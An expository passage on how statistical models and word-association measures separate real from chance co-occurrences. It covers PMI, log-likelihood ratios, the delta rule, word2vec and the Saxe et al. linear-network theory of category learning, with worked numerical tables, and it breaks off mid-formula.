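# Distinguishing coherent from coincidental associations in statistically trained models

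## What it means for an association to be coincidental

A statistically trained model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Such training strengthens whatever recurs in the data. Much of this reflects how the world works, but some of it recurs by luck, because of how somebody collected the data, or because many people copied the same mistake. The training procedure receives all of it in the same form. One question in machine learning is whether training can tell these cases apart or whether a separate step has to select and check what a model has learned. There are older versions of this question in statistics and the psychology of learning.

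Two things are statistically associated when the presence of one makes the other more or less likely. People estimate associations from co-occurrence, which is how often two things appear together, such as two words in one sentence. A high count alone does not show an association. For example, "the" appears in sentences with nearly every English noun, so it does little to predict which noun comes next. Statisticians therefore test whether a count is higher than chance would produce.

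### Five reasons why a pair recurs

Dark clouds and rain go together because the clouds produce the rain. This is a real regularity, so it will appear again in next year's weather, and anyone who knows some physics could have guessed it.

The link between a friend's name and her birthday is an arbitrary fact. It is true, and the name and date appear together on the forms she fills in, but nobody could work out the date from anything else they know about her or from other people's birthdays.

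A coincidental association is a link that recurs in one data set by chance and that nobody should expect in new data from the same source. In sixteen consecutive United States presidential elections, from 1940 to 2000, the result of a particular Washington Redskins football game before the vote matched whether the president's party kept the White House. The match then failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016. If each match is a coin toss, sixteen in a row have a probability of 1 in 65,536, but the streak is weaker evidence of a real link than this figure suggests, because a determined fan could search a great many teams, games and statistics for a match.

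Umbrellas can be a misleading cue for rain. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a developer who wants to label photographs by whether it is raining but has no rain data, and so uses people carrying umbrellas as a stand-in. In some cultures, the entry adds, people may carry umbrellas against the sun. If all the photographs come from one wet northern city, umbrellas will predict rain in every new batch from that city but fail in places where people use them for shade. More data from the same city will make the link look stronger, whereas more data makes a coincidence look weaker. Papers often call such a cue a spurious correlation, but statisticians also use that term for coincidences.

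The last kind is a falsehood that people repeat consistently, such as the claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains. A better documented example is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no technique. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that a Russian chemist flagged it in November 2022, and that the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in several published papers. Magazinov suspected that faulty digital processing of a two-column article from 1959 had created it. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) reports that the phrase has since entered AI systems, which preserve and reinforce it.

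These examples distinguish three easily confused properties of a link: recurrence, coherence with other knowledge, and truth. The birthday is true but coheres with almost nothing else. "Vegetative electron microscopy" recurs and even fits the pattern of real terms such as "scanning electron microscopy" and "transmission electron microscopy", which also put an adjective first, but it is nonsense. One can count recurrences within a data set, but judging coherence requires comparing different parts of the data, and truth may depend on facts that the data do not contain.

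### Training by prediction

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. The simplest models have a handful of weights, and large language models have billions. To adjust them, a developer needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. Google defines loss as the distance between a prediction and its label, which is the answer attached to the example. For a language model, the label is the word that came next in the text, whether or not the text was correct, and the loss is high when the model gave that word a low probability.

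Gradient descent computes, for each weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss on the current examples, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The procedure then repeats with the next examples.

A model can lower its loss by memorising or by generalising. Memorisation means fitting a training example in a way that does not help to predict other examples, while generalisation means correctly predicting examples that were not in the training data. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes that the literature has several definitions of memorisation, and that a prominent one counts the word-for-word reproduction of training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) object that reproduction is weak evidence of memorisation. If the training data contain the value of 2 to the power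 of 100, a 31-digit number, and the model later outputs it, the model may have stored the digits or may be able to calculate them.

"How much do language models memorize?" separates information about a particular data set from information about the process that generated the data. It measures the first in bits, as the reduction in an example's description length when the trained model is available in addition to a reference model that already captures the general pattern. To isolate memorisation, the paper uses models trained on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached that capacity, and only after that did they begin to learn reusable patterns in place of memorising.

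In practice, developers test for coincidental associations by evaluating the model on held-out data, which they keep out of training. A model that does well on the training data but badly on held-out data has overfitted. The usual remedy is regularisation, which is any pressure during training toward simpler or smaller weights. The common form, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it.

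Testing on held-out data usually exposes coincidences, because a chance pattern is unlikely to recur in new data. A model that learned the football rule from elections up to 2000 would have got 2004 wrong. Held-out data does not expose the umbrella cue if the held-out photographs come from the same wet city, or a falsehood if the held-out texts also contain it. It is also a poor test of arbitrary facts, which can be memorised and still be correct. Knowing one person's birthday does not help a model predict a stranger's, so storing it counts as memorisation, even though storing it is the only way to get it right.

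### Counting and error correction

The oldest theory of association is based on counting. Philosophers from Locke and Hume onward held that things often experienced together become linked in the mind. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Sharp, 2024) traces the history of this tradition. A counting learner adds to the link between a cue and an outcome each time they appear together. If it also divides this count by the number of times the cue appeared, it gets the proportion of the cue's appearances that the outcome followed.

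The delta rule works from mistakes instead:

change in weight = learning rate × (outcome − summed prediction)

In symbols,

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_{j} w_j\Big),$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), and the sum runs over the cues present on that occasion. Only those cues change. Widrow and Hoff published the rule in 1960, and the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner arrived at the same mathematics in 1972 while trying to explain how animals learn. The important word is "summed". All the cues present contribute to a single prediction and share a single error, so a cue gains nothing when its companions already predict the outcome.

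The delta rule is also gradient descent in its simplest setting, with half the squared error as the loss. Raising the weight of a cue that is present raises the prediction by the same amount, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is minus the error. A gradient descent step therefore changes the weight in proportion to the error, exactly as the delta rule does.

Take a diner who gets a rash after every dish with peanuts (cue A). Some of these dishes also contain chilli (cue B), and the diner never eats chilli without peanuts. Counting gives both cues full strength, because a rash followed every appearance of each. Here is the delta rule on the same meals, alternating between the two kinds of dish, with both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.25:

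| Meal | Cues present | Summed prediction | Error | Weight of A afterwards | Weight of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | A and B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | A | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 4 | A and B | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 5 | A | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 6 | A and B | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 7 | A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
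| 8 | A and B | 1.05 | −0.05 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

Chilli's weight rises at first. At meal 8 the two cues together predict more than one rash, so the error turns negative and chilli's weight falls even though the rash appeared. Animals show a similar effect, known as overexpectation. When Rescorla rewarded two already trained signals together, the animals responded less to each one. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* explains this by the same negative error. After sixty meals A is 0.99 and B is 0.01. The weights can settle only at A = 1 and B = 0, because the peanut-only meals require A to equal 1 and the mixed meals require A and B to add up to 1.

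The weight a model gives a cue depends on when training stops, as well as on where further training would lead. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) describes an error-correcting learner as one that starts by tracking raw co-occurrence and reaches a cue's real predictive value only with further training. In the example, if the developer had stopped after six meals, chilli's weight would have been near its peak. Stopping early is a standard form of regularisation, used to limit overfitting, but it can leave a redundant cue with weight that more training would have removed.

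B's zero means only that chilli adds nothing to the prediction once peanuts are in the dish. The diner has never eaten chilli alone, so it might still cause a rash by itself. The rule ends at zero because it assumes that the effects of cues add up. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) measures how much the result depends on that assumption. If A appears alone for p occasions before B joins it, the delta rule reduces what B would otherwise have gained by a fraction 1 − (1 − η)^p, which is 94% for ten occasions at the learning rate above, while counting does not reduce it at all. In one of the paper's simulations, the reduction was 94% when the combination of the two cues was exactly the sum of its parts, and 67% when Qiao rescaled the combination so that it was not.

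Qiao then looked for the effect in small trained networks with attention layers, the components that link items in a model's input. The effect appeared in layers that update by the delta rule, which had an index of 0.084, compared with 0.002 for layers that update by counting. This index was a different and less sensitive measure than the one used in the simulations. The standard attention of most language models has no exact counterpart among the learning rules, but it behaved like counting in these tests. The experiment tested links that a network forms while it reads its input, so it cannot show what months of gradient descent do to the weights.

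The delta rule describes animal learning only roughly. Jones and Pearce (2014), in *The fate of redundant cues*, used sugar water as the reward to train rats on the peanuts-and-chilli design and on a second design, in which cue Y was rewarded when it appeared with cue B but not when it appeared with cue C. If all cues learn at the same rate, the delta rule gives the redundant cue in the first design a strength of 0 and gives Y a third of full strength, but the rats responded more to the redundant cue than to Y. The worked example still holds for a linear model trained on squared error, because there the result follows from arithmetic.

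These corrections can't separate peanuts from chilli if the two always appear together, as they would without the peanut-only meals. Both weights then receive the same correction every time, so the difference between them never changes. If both start at zero, both end at 0.5, which is the sharing of credit that Sharp describes. If A starts at 0.4 and the other at zero, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict the rash perfectly, so the data don't favor one split over another.

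Regularisation sometimes determines the split anyway. A penalty on squared weights favours an even split, where the squares add up to 0.5, over putting all the weight on one cue, where they add up to 1. A penalty on absolute weights, another common form, is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour either. Neither result is evidence about chilli, but a single dish of chilli without peanuts would be. Collections of photographs lack this kind of example when an object and its background always appear together.

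Researchers use "coherence" in several technical senses. In the theory of linear networks, it is a number that describes a category of items. In studies of gradient descent, it is the degree to which different examples push the weights in the same direction. A coherent error is a wrong answer that comes from applying one false rule consistently. None of these senses means "true", and each is defined where it comes up. The cases range from counts of word pairs to systems that generate candidate answers and check them. The same three questions apply to each case: what kind of association the researchers planted or found, what happened to it during training, and what extra information, if any, separated it from the rest.

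## Word pairs in a text corpus

One of the simplest statistical models of language is a table that records how often each word directly follows another. A program fills in the table by reading a body of text, called a corpus, and adding one to the matching cell for each pair of adjacent words. The table has no weights to adjust and makes no predictions, so the only way to separate real pairs from coincidental ones is by arithmetic on the counts.

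### Strength and reliability

Two words are independent if the presence of one makes no difference to the probability of the other. The probability of finding them together is then the product of their separate probabilities, which gives an expected count of

$$E = N \cdot P(x) \cdot P(y) = \frac{n_x\, n_y}{N},$$

where N is the number of words in the corpus and the two n's are the counts of each word. Suppose "strong" occurs 2,000 times and "tea" 500 times in a corpus of 10 million words. Chance alone would put "tea" directly after "strong" 0.1 times. If the pair turns up 40 times, it is 400 times as common as independence predicts.

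Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} = \log_2 \frac{\text{observed count}}{\text{expected count}}.$$

A pointwise mutual information (PMI) of zero means the word pair is exactly as common as chance predicts, and each extra bit doubles the ratio of observed to expected frequency. "Strong tea" would have a PMI of 8.6 bits. Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks proposed the measure for word associations in 1989, and it is still widely used.

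PMI overrates rare pairs because it is a ratio, which does not depend on the number of observations. In a corpus of 10 million words, two words that each occur once and happen to be neighbours have a PMI of 23.3 bits, the highest possible in that corpus. Two words that each occur 1,000 times, always together, have a PMI of only 13.3 bits. If 100,000 different words occur once each, about 1,000 pairs of them will be neighbours by chance and tie for first place in the ranking.

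Dunning (1998), in *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences*, explains the problem as a confusion of two properties. An association can be strong, and the evidence for it can be reliable, but neither implies the other. A pair seen once and never apart is as strong as possible and proves almost nothing, whereas a very large corpus can make a researcher nearly certain of a very slight association. In 1993 Dunning had proposed a measure of reliability for word pairs, the log-likelihood ratio. It compares the best explanation of the counts that assumes independence with the best explanation that doesn't:

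$$G^2 = -2 \ln \frac{\text{highest probability of the counts under independence}}{\text{highest probability of the counts under any model}} = 2 \sum O \ln \frac{O}{E}.$$

The sum runs over four observed counts O and their expected counts E: the places where both words appear, where only the first does, where only the second does, and where neither does. If a corpus doubles in size with the same proportions, every PMI stays the same but every log-likelihood ratio doubles. The two words that appeared together once score about 34, and the two that appeared together 1,000 times score about 20,400, so the second pair now correctly ranks higher.

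The standard statistical test for such tables, Pearson's chi-squared, becomes unreliable when an expected count is below about 5, as nearly all counts of word pairs are. The test approximates counts by a bell curve. Dunning calculates how large the error can be for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 on each of 100 trials. The true chance of seeing it at least once is about 1 in 1,000, but the bell curve gives about 1 in 10^217. The log-likelihood ratio is much more reliable, though converting it into a probability is still an approximation. For the two words that appeared together once, the usual conversion gives 5 in a billion, while the true probability is 1 in 10 million.

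### A shuffled corpus

A corpus with no real associations at all makes it possible to see what chance produces. Take 10,000 different words, use each of them 1,000 times, and shuffle the resulting 10 million words into random order. Every ordered pair of neighbours has an expected count of 0.1, and there are 100 million possible pairs. The Poisson formula gives the probability that a pair with expected count μ occurs exactly k times:

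$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

| Occurrences | PMI (bits) | Log-likelihood ratio | Number of pairs that reach this count by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 468,000 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 14.6 | 15,500 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 21.7 | 385 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 29.4 | 8 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 37.4 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 45.8 | 0.002 |

About 15,500 pairs occur three or more times. Each is at least 30 times as common as independence predicts, and each is a coincidence. A given pair occurs that often in only about one in 6,500 shuffles, so a researcher who had picked one pair in advance and found it three times would be right to take it seriously. But these pairs, like the football rule for presidential elections, were selected after the fact from many candidates, in this case 100 million. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

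The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false pair in the whole corpus below 5%, the probability for a single pair has to be below 0.05 divided by 100 million, or 5 in 10 billion. The probability of six or more occurrences is about 13 in 10 billion, which is too high, but the probability of seven or more is about 0.2 in 10 billion, so a pair must occur at least seven times to pass.

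In real text, this strictness excludes some genuine pairs that occur only four or five times. Someone compiling a dictionary might prefer a threshold of five, which lets in about eight coincidences, and remove those by hand.

Held-out data can also expose coincidental pairs without any formula. If the researcher shuffles the words again and looks up the 15,500 pairs in the new order, about 90% of them will not occur at all, and only about two will occur three times again. To tell whether a pair is coincidental, the researcher therefore needs its count and either the number of candidate pairs or fresh text.

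### What more text cures

If the shuffled corpus grows to a billion words with the same 10,000-word vocabulary, the expected count of each pair rises from 0.1 to 10. The Bonferroni threshold rises to 36 occurrences, which is only 3.6 times the expected count. That is a PMI of 1.8 bits, compared with 6.1 bits in the smaller corpus. Because coincidental pairs now exceed the expected count by a much smaller factor, a researcher can detect real associations that were too weak to detect in the smaller one.

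A corpus's vocabulary grows as text is added. Dunning estimated that words occurring less than once in 50,000 words make up about a third of running English. More text makes it clear whether associations between common words are coherent or coincidental, but it also adds new rare pairs for which this is unclear.

Common words have the same problem in longer phrases. The same 10,000 words form a trillion possible three-word sequences, so each has an expected count of 1/100,000 in the corpus of 10 million words. Any sequence that occurs once is 100,000 times as common as expected, and one starts at nearly every position in the corpus. Keeping the expected count at 0.1 would require a corpus of 100 billion words for three-word sequences and a quadrillion words for four-word sequences.

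The zero counts in the table are also misleading. About 90 million of the 100 million possible pairs never occur in the first shuffled corpus, although nothing rules them out, and a program that treated them as impossible would rule out 90% of the pairs in the next shuffle. Dunning describes how a group at IBM handled both difficulties in a model that predicted each word from the two before it. Even with nearly a billion words of training text, most three-word counts were too small to trust. The group therefore blended estimates based on three-word sequences, pairs and single words, and used held-out text to set the proportions. The blend gave heavy weight to longer sequences only where they helped to predict the held-out text. The method used more than 100,000 separate proportions and is an early example of adding a selection step to a model that otherwise only counts.

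These methods only test whether an association is due to chance. Dunning calculates from ordinary word frequencies that a typical six-word sequence should appear about once in ten trillion words, yet he had seen "Staff writer of the Wall Street Journal" hundreds of times. The phrase recurs because a newspaper keeps printing it, so it correctly passes any test against chance. "Vegetative electron microscopy" would also pass once enough papers had copied it.

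In a very large corpus, nearly every pair of common words is statistically significant, because grammar and subject matter push the words some way from independence. Chaudhari, Damani and Laxman (2010), in *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association*, therefore took only documents that contain both words and tested whether the words stand closer together than they would if each document were shuffled. In a document of 400 words where a pair occurs four times, shuffling would bring at least three of the four occurrences within a span of 20 words 9% of the time, so even three close occurrences are weak evidence. The test doesn't treat two words as associated merely because they belong to the same topic.

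Chaudhari and colleagues also compared several measures, using Wikipedia as the corpus and lists of word pairs as benchmarks for word association. Their own measure and the older Ochiai coefficient did best, the log-likelihood ratio was in the next group, and PMI did poorly. The benchmarks test how well a measure agrees with people about which words belong together, not how well it rules out chance, but PMI is weak at both.

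### Patterns that size makes unavoidable

More data made coincidences weaker in the shuffled corpus, but Calude and Longo (2016) argue in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that more data makes them unavoidable. They were replying to a 2008 *Wired* essay by the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, who claimed that correlations in huge databases could replace scientific theories. Their main tool is Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure must be before it has to contain some pattern.

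The standard example is a party of six people, any two of whom are either acquaintances or strangers. Such a party always contains three people who all know each other or three who are all strangers. One guest, Ann, either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If any two of those three know each other, they form a trio of acquaintances with Ann, and if no two do, the three are a trio of strangers. The same argument, with acquaintances and strangers swapped, applies if Ann is a stranger to three.

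By a related theorem, every string of nine 0s and 1s contains three identical digits that are evenly spaced. The eight-digit string 01100110 has no such triple, but adding a 0 creates one at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 creates one at positions 3, 6 and 9. Similar theorems cover patterns of any chosen size and hold for every large enough database, including one filled in by tossing coins. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious, and that no algorithm can distinguish correlations due to a database's size from the others.

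The theorems are correct, but in them "correlation" means a set of items in which every group of a given size has the same label, such as three guests who all know each other. The paper introduces correlation in the ordinary sense, where one thing makes another more or less likely, as when ice cream sales rise with the temperature. It then proves its results about the other sense.

The theorems also don't specify which pattern will appear. Suppose nine coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, give 0 at positions 1, 5 and 9. The next nine tosses are certain to contain three equal digits at equal distances somewhere, but the chance that positions 1, 5 and 9 will all be 0 again is 1 in 8, whatever the first nine tosses were. Only the existence of some pattern carries over to new data, and a prediction needs a particular one. Testing on held-out data therefore exposes these regularities as easily as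 it exposed the chance pairs in the shuffled corpus. The claim that no algorithm can pick out these regularities is at most true of an algorithm that has one fixed database and cannot get more data.

Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, calculate how much regularity the theorems guarantee. They use a formula that Goodman proved in 1959 for the smallest possible number of uniform trios, in which all three guests know each other or all three are strangers. Among six guests, at least 2 of the 20 trios are uniform, and the guaranteed share approaches a quarter as the party grows. If coin tosses decide who knows whom, the average share is a quarter at any size of party, or 5 trios among six guests. For every pattern of this kind, the guaranteed amount is never larger than the chance average, because the minimum over all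 possible databases can't exceed the average over random ones. A researcher who has compared a result with chance has therefore already allowed for the regularity that Ramsey theory guarantees.

Pawliuk and Waddell propose treating any excess over the guaranteed minimum as potentially meaningful. That threshold is too low when one relation is more common than the other. If 90% of pairs at a party are acquaintances, assigned at random, 73% of the trios are uniform, and the excess is due only to the high proportion of acquaintances. The paper's second comparison, with a random network, is more useful if that network has the same proportion of acquaintances. It then works like the expected count for word pairs.

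The claim about the majority of correlations rests separately on the fact that most long strings have no description shorter than themselves. Calude and Longo calculate that a random string of 2,048 binary digits has a chance below 1 in 10^82 of shrinking by 13.6%. This result applies to the set of all possible databases, nearly all of which are noise, but people don't collect data by drawing at random from that set. Ordinary files of English text shrink by more than half, so by the paper's own arithmetic they are very different from typical random strings. The argument still supports the point about multiple comparisons, that a search through enough possible patterns will find some by luck.

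### From counts to trained models

Word2vec, which researchers at Google released in 2013, replaced the table of counts with training. It gives each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and in its best-known version gradient descent adjusts the vectors so that they distinguish real pairs of nearby words from fake ones. The program makes k fake pairs for every real one by drawing the second word at random. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 what this training aims at. If the vectors are long enough to give every pair its own score, the best score is

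$$w \cdot c = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k,$$

where w is the vector of the first word, c is the vector of the second, and the dot stands for multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The reason is short. A pair with expected count E turns up about k × E times among the fakes, because the fakes pair words independently. The best score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real, which is the observed count divided by k × E, and that is PMI with log k subtracted. In mathematical terms, word2vec approximately factorises a table of shifted PMI values, which means that it writes one large table as the product of two smaller ones.

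A learner that corrects its errors thus arrives at roughly the statistic that a researcher could have computed from the counts. With long enough vectors, it would also reproduce the 15,500 chance pairs in the shuffled corpus. Shorter vectors prevent this. With 300 numbers per word, the two smaller tables hold 6 million numbers in total, while the full table has 100 million cells, so training has to use those numbers for patterns that many cells share. In real text, "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" have similar neighbours, so the same numbers can serve both, but a shuffled corpus has no such similarities to exploit. Short vectors therefore act as regularisation by favouring widely shared patterns. In linear networks, training also picks up the strongest shared patterns first.

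Counts also describe large language models well, especially early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Some were transformers, the design on which most language models are based, and others used two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. For tens of thousands of words in web sentences absent from the training data, the study compared each model's probability for the word with the probability predicted from counts of one to five consecutive words.

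During training, the models' predictions first matched the frequencies of single words most closely, then those of pairs, then those of three-word sequences, and so on up to five. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, especially in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues tried to reconstruct the predictions from three quantities: single-word frequency, the five-word probability, and how similar in meaning the word was to its context. When word frequency had its greatest influence, these three accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the predictions. After the earliest training steps, they always accounted for at least half. Late in training, the models still gave common words more probability than the five-word counts justified.

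This order matches the reliability of the counts. A modest amount of text is enough to estimate how common a word is, but most five-word sequences remain rare in any corpus. The order doesn't show that the models learn a sequence only once the evidence for it is good, because the study didn't separate sequences that recur for a reason from those that recur by luck, and a close match with the counts could include both. The five-word measure also partly reflects shorter sequences, because the researchers fell back on a shorter sequence when a five-word one was missing from the training data. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million weights, so there is less evidence that the pattern holds across designs at large sizes.

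Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, asked more directly whether learning goes beyond co-occurrence. They trained small models on transcripts of children talking with adults, which include notes on what is happening in the scene. They gave "book" in a scene note and "book" in speech unrelated code numbers, so the model had to learn from the data that the two belong together. They then tested whether a scene note that mentions a book makes the spoken word "book" more likely than a note that mentions something else, such as a toy. They used 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each, and called the average increase in log probability the grounding gain.

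They also counted, for each noun, how many stretches of 512 words or symbols in the training data contained both forms. Early in training, these counts predicted increasingly well which nouns had the largest gain. Later they predicted this less well, although the gain kept growing. This pattern appeared in transformers, including one trained on dialogues about photographs, and in a version of Mamba. In an LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary, the fit with the counts kept rising and the gain stayed small.

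Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain what the models learned. The declining fit is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model probably learns frequent pairs first, and once it has learned the rarer ones equally well, the counts will no longer predict which nouns have the largest gain, even if it learned every link from co-occurrence. The counts also weren't corrected for how common each word is, so a model that was moving from raw counts toward something like PMI could produce the same decline.

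In a more informative experiment, the researchers identified attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, that linked the scene word to the point just before the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, switching these heads off raised the model's average surprisal at the correct word (the negative logarithm of its probability) from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. So the model had developed a specific mechanism for using the current scene, which a table of raw counts does not have. But all 100 links in the test were true. The researchers included no coincidental pairs, such as a scene word that happened to appear several times alongside an unrelated spoken word, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have developed the same mechanism for those.

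## Categories learned by a linear network

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives a formula for what a simple network will have learned after a given number of training steps. No formula does this for a transformer, which is much more complex. The simple network learns which properties belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. It is linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The formula gives the order in which the network learns associations, the time each one takes, and how large a group of related associations must be to stand out from noise.

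### Coherent covariation

The idea behind the model predates its mathematics. In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland studied small networks that learned facts about animals and plants. The networks separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual species last. Rogers and McClelland attributed this order to coherent covariation, the tendency of a whole set of properties to be present or absent together. For example, an animal usually has feathers, wings and a beak or lacks all three, whereas yellow things have little in common besides their color.

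Measures such as PMI score each pair separately, so they cannot detect this kind of mutual support. Saxe and colleagues found a way to calculate that support for a whole table of items and properties at once.

### A table as a sum of patterns

The paper's example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, and each item has one property that the others lack. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, the version below adds growth, which all four items share, and roots, which the two plants share.

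| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has one number for every item, one number for every property, and an overall strength s. A pattern's contribution to the cell for a given item and property is the product of the item's number, the property's number, and s. The contributions of all the patterns add up to the original table.

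Here the first pattern gives all four items the same number and describes the average item, with a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The second has positive numbers for the animals and negative ones for the plants, with a strength of √3, or about 1.73. Its largest positive number for a property is for movement and its largest negative one is for roots. Flying and swimming also have positive numbers, because only animals do either. The third pattern contrasts the canary with the salmon, and the fourth contrasts the oak with the rose, each with a strength of 1. In general, a pattern is strong when it consistently involves many items and many properties.

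### Why strong patterns come first

The network has a hidden layer between its inputs, one for each item, and its outputs, one for each property. An association therefore passes through two weights in a row. Let a be the product of these two weights for one pattern, so that training has to raise a from nearly zero to s. A small change in one weight affects the prediction in proportion to the other weight, which means that gradient descent barely moves either of them while both are small. If the two are about equal, their product follows

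$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2}{\tau}\, a\,(s - a),$$

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. While a is small, it grows like money at compound interest, at a rate proportional to s. The time it takes to rise from a small starting value ε to within ε of s is

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 takes about 2.7τ to learn, and one of strength 0.5 takes about 12.4τ. Smaller starting weights make each rise more abrupt relative to the wait before it, so the network learns in stages.

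A network without a hidden layer has a single weight for each pair of item and property. Its patterns follow da/dt = (s − a)/τ, so they all cover the same fraction of the distance to their final value s in the same time. The learning time becomes τ ln(s/ε), which is 8.0τ for the strong pattern and 6.2τ for the weak one. The weak pattern finishes slightly earlier because it has less distance to cover. This is the delta rule with a separate cue for each item, so what the network learns about canaries doesn't change its predictions about salmon.

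The one-layer and two-layer networks can represent exactly the same associations, because multiplying by two sets of weights in a row is equivalent to multiplying by one. The bias toward strong patterns therefore comes entirely from how training proceeds, which depends in part on the loss. In a simplified model of next-word prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that the network learns broader categories sooner under ordinary squared error, but learns all the patterns at once under a reweighted version.

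### A temporary false belief

Because the network learns the patterns in stages, its prediction that a salmon can fly temporarily rises above the correct value of zero. Three of the four patterns contribute to this prediction. The pattern for the average item adds 0.25, because one of the four items flies, and the pattern for animals and plants adds another 0.25. The pattern that contrasts the canary with the salmon subtracts 0.5, which brings the total to zero, but the network learns this pattern later than the other two. The table shows the predictions through training when every pattern starts at a strength of 0.001.

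| Time (in τ) | Canary can move | Canary can fly | Salmon can fly | Every true link, no hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At 2.6τ the network treats the salmon as an animal but has learned little that separates it from the canary, and half of the animals in the table can fly. Saxe and colleagues call the resulting association between the salmon and flying an illusory correlation. They compare it to some young children's belief that worms have bones, which they could not have learned from direct experience. The network without a hidden layer never makes this mistake. If its weights start at zero, its prediction that the salmon can fly stays at zero throughout.

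The table also shows that coherent covariation affects how quickly the network learns true associations. "Canary can move" and "canary can fly" each appear exactly once in the data, so counting would not distinguish them. The network learns "canary can move" much sooner because the salmon can move too.

In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) found the same course of learning in a very small transformer with one attention head. They trained it on 92 sentences about eight plants and animals, such as "robin can fly". The model first learned which words are common after "can" or "has", whatever the subject. It then learned the differences between the items roughly in order of their strength: plants from animals, trees from flowers, and finally the pine from the oak. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves.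 The model's prediction of "leaves" after "pine has" rose at first and fell only when the model began to separate the two trees.

In this case, further training corrected a false early prediction. If the pine's missing leaves had been a recording error, the data and the course of training would have been the same, but the model would have started with the right answer and then learned the error. A learner of this kind initially smooths over any departure from a category, whether it is a real exception or a mistake in the records.

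### How coherent a category must be

Real data are noisier than the table of four items, and Saxe and colleagues also calculated when a category is large and consistent enough to emerge from noise. Suppose that a table has N_o items and N_f features. A category consists of K_o of the items and K_f of the features, and each of its items has each of its features with probability p. Elsewhere in the table, features are present with a lower probability q. Category coherence is then

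$$C = \text{SNR} \times \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)},$$

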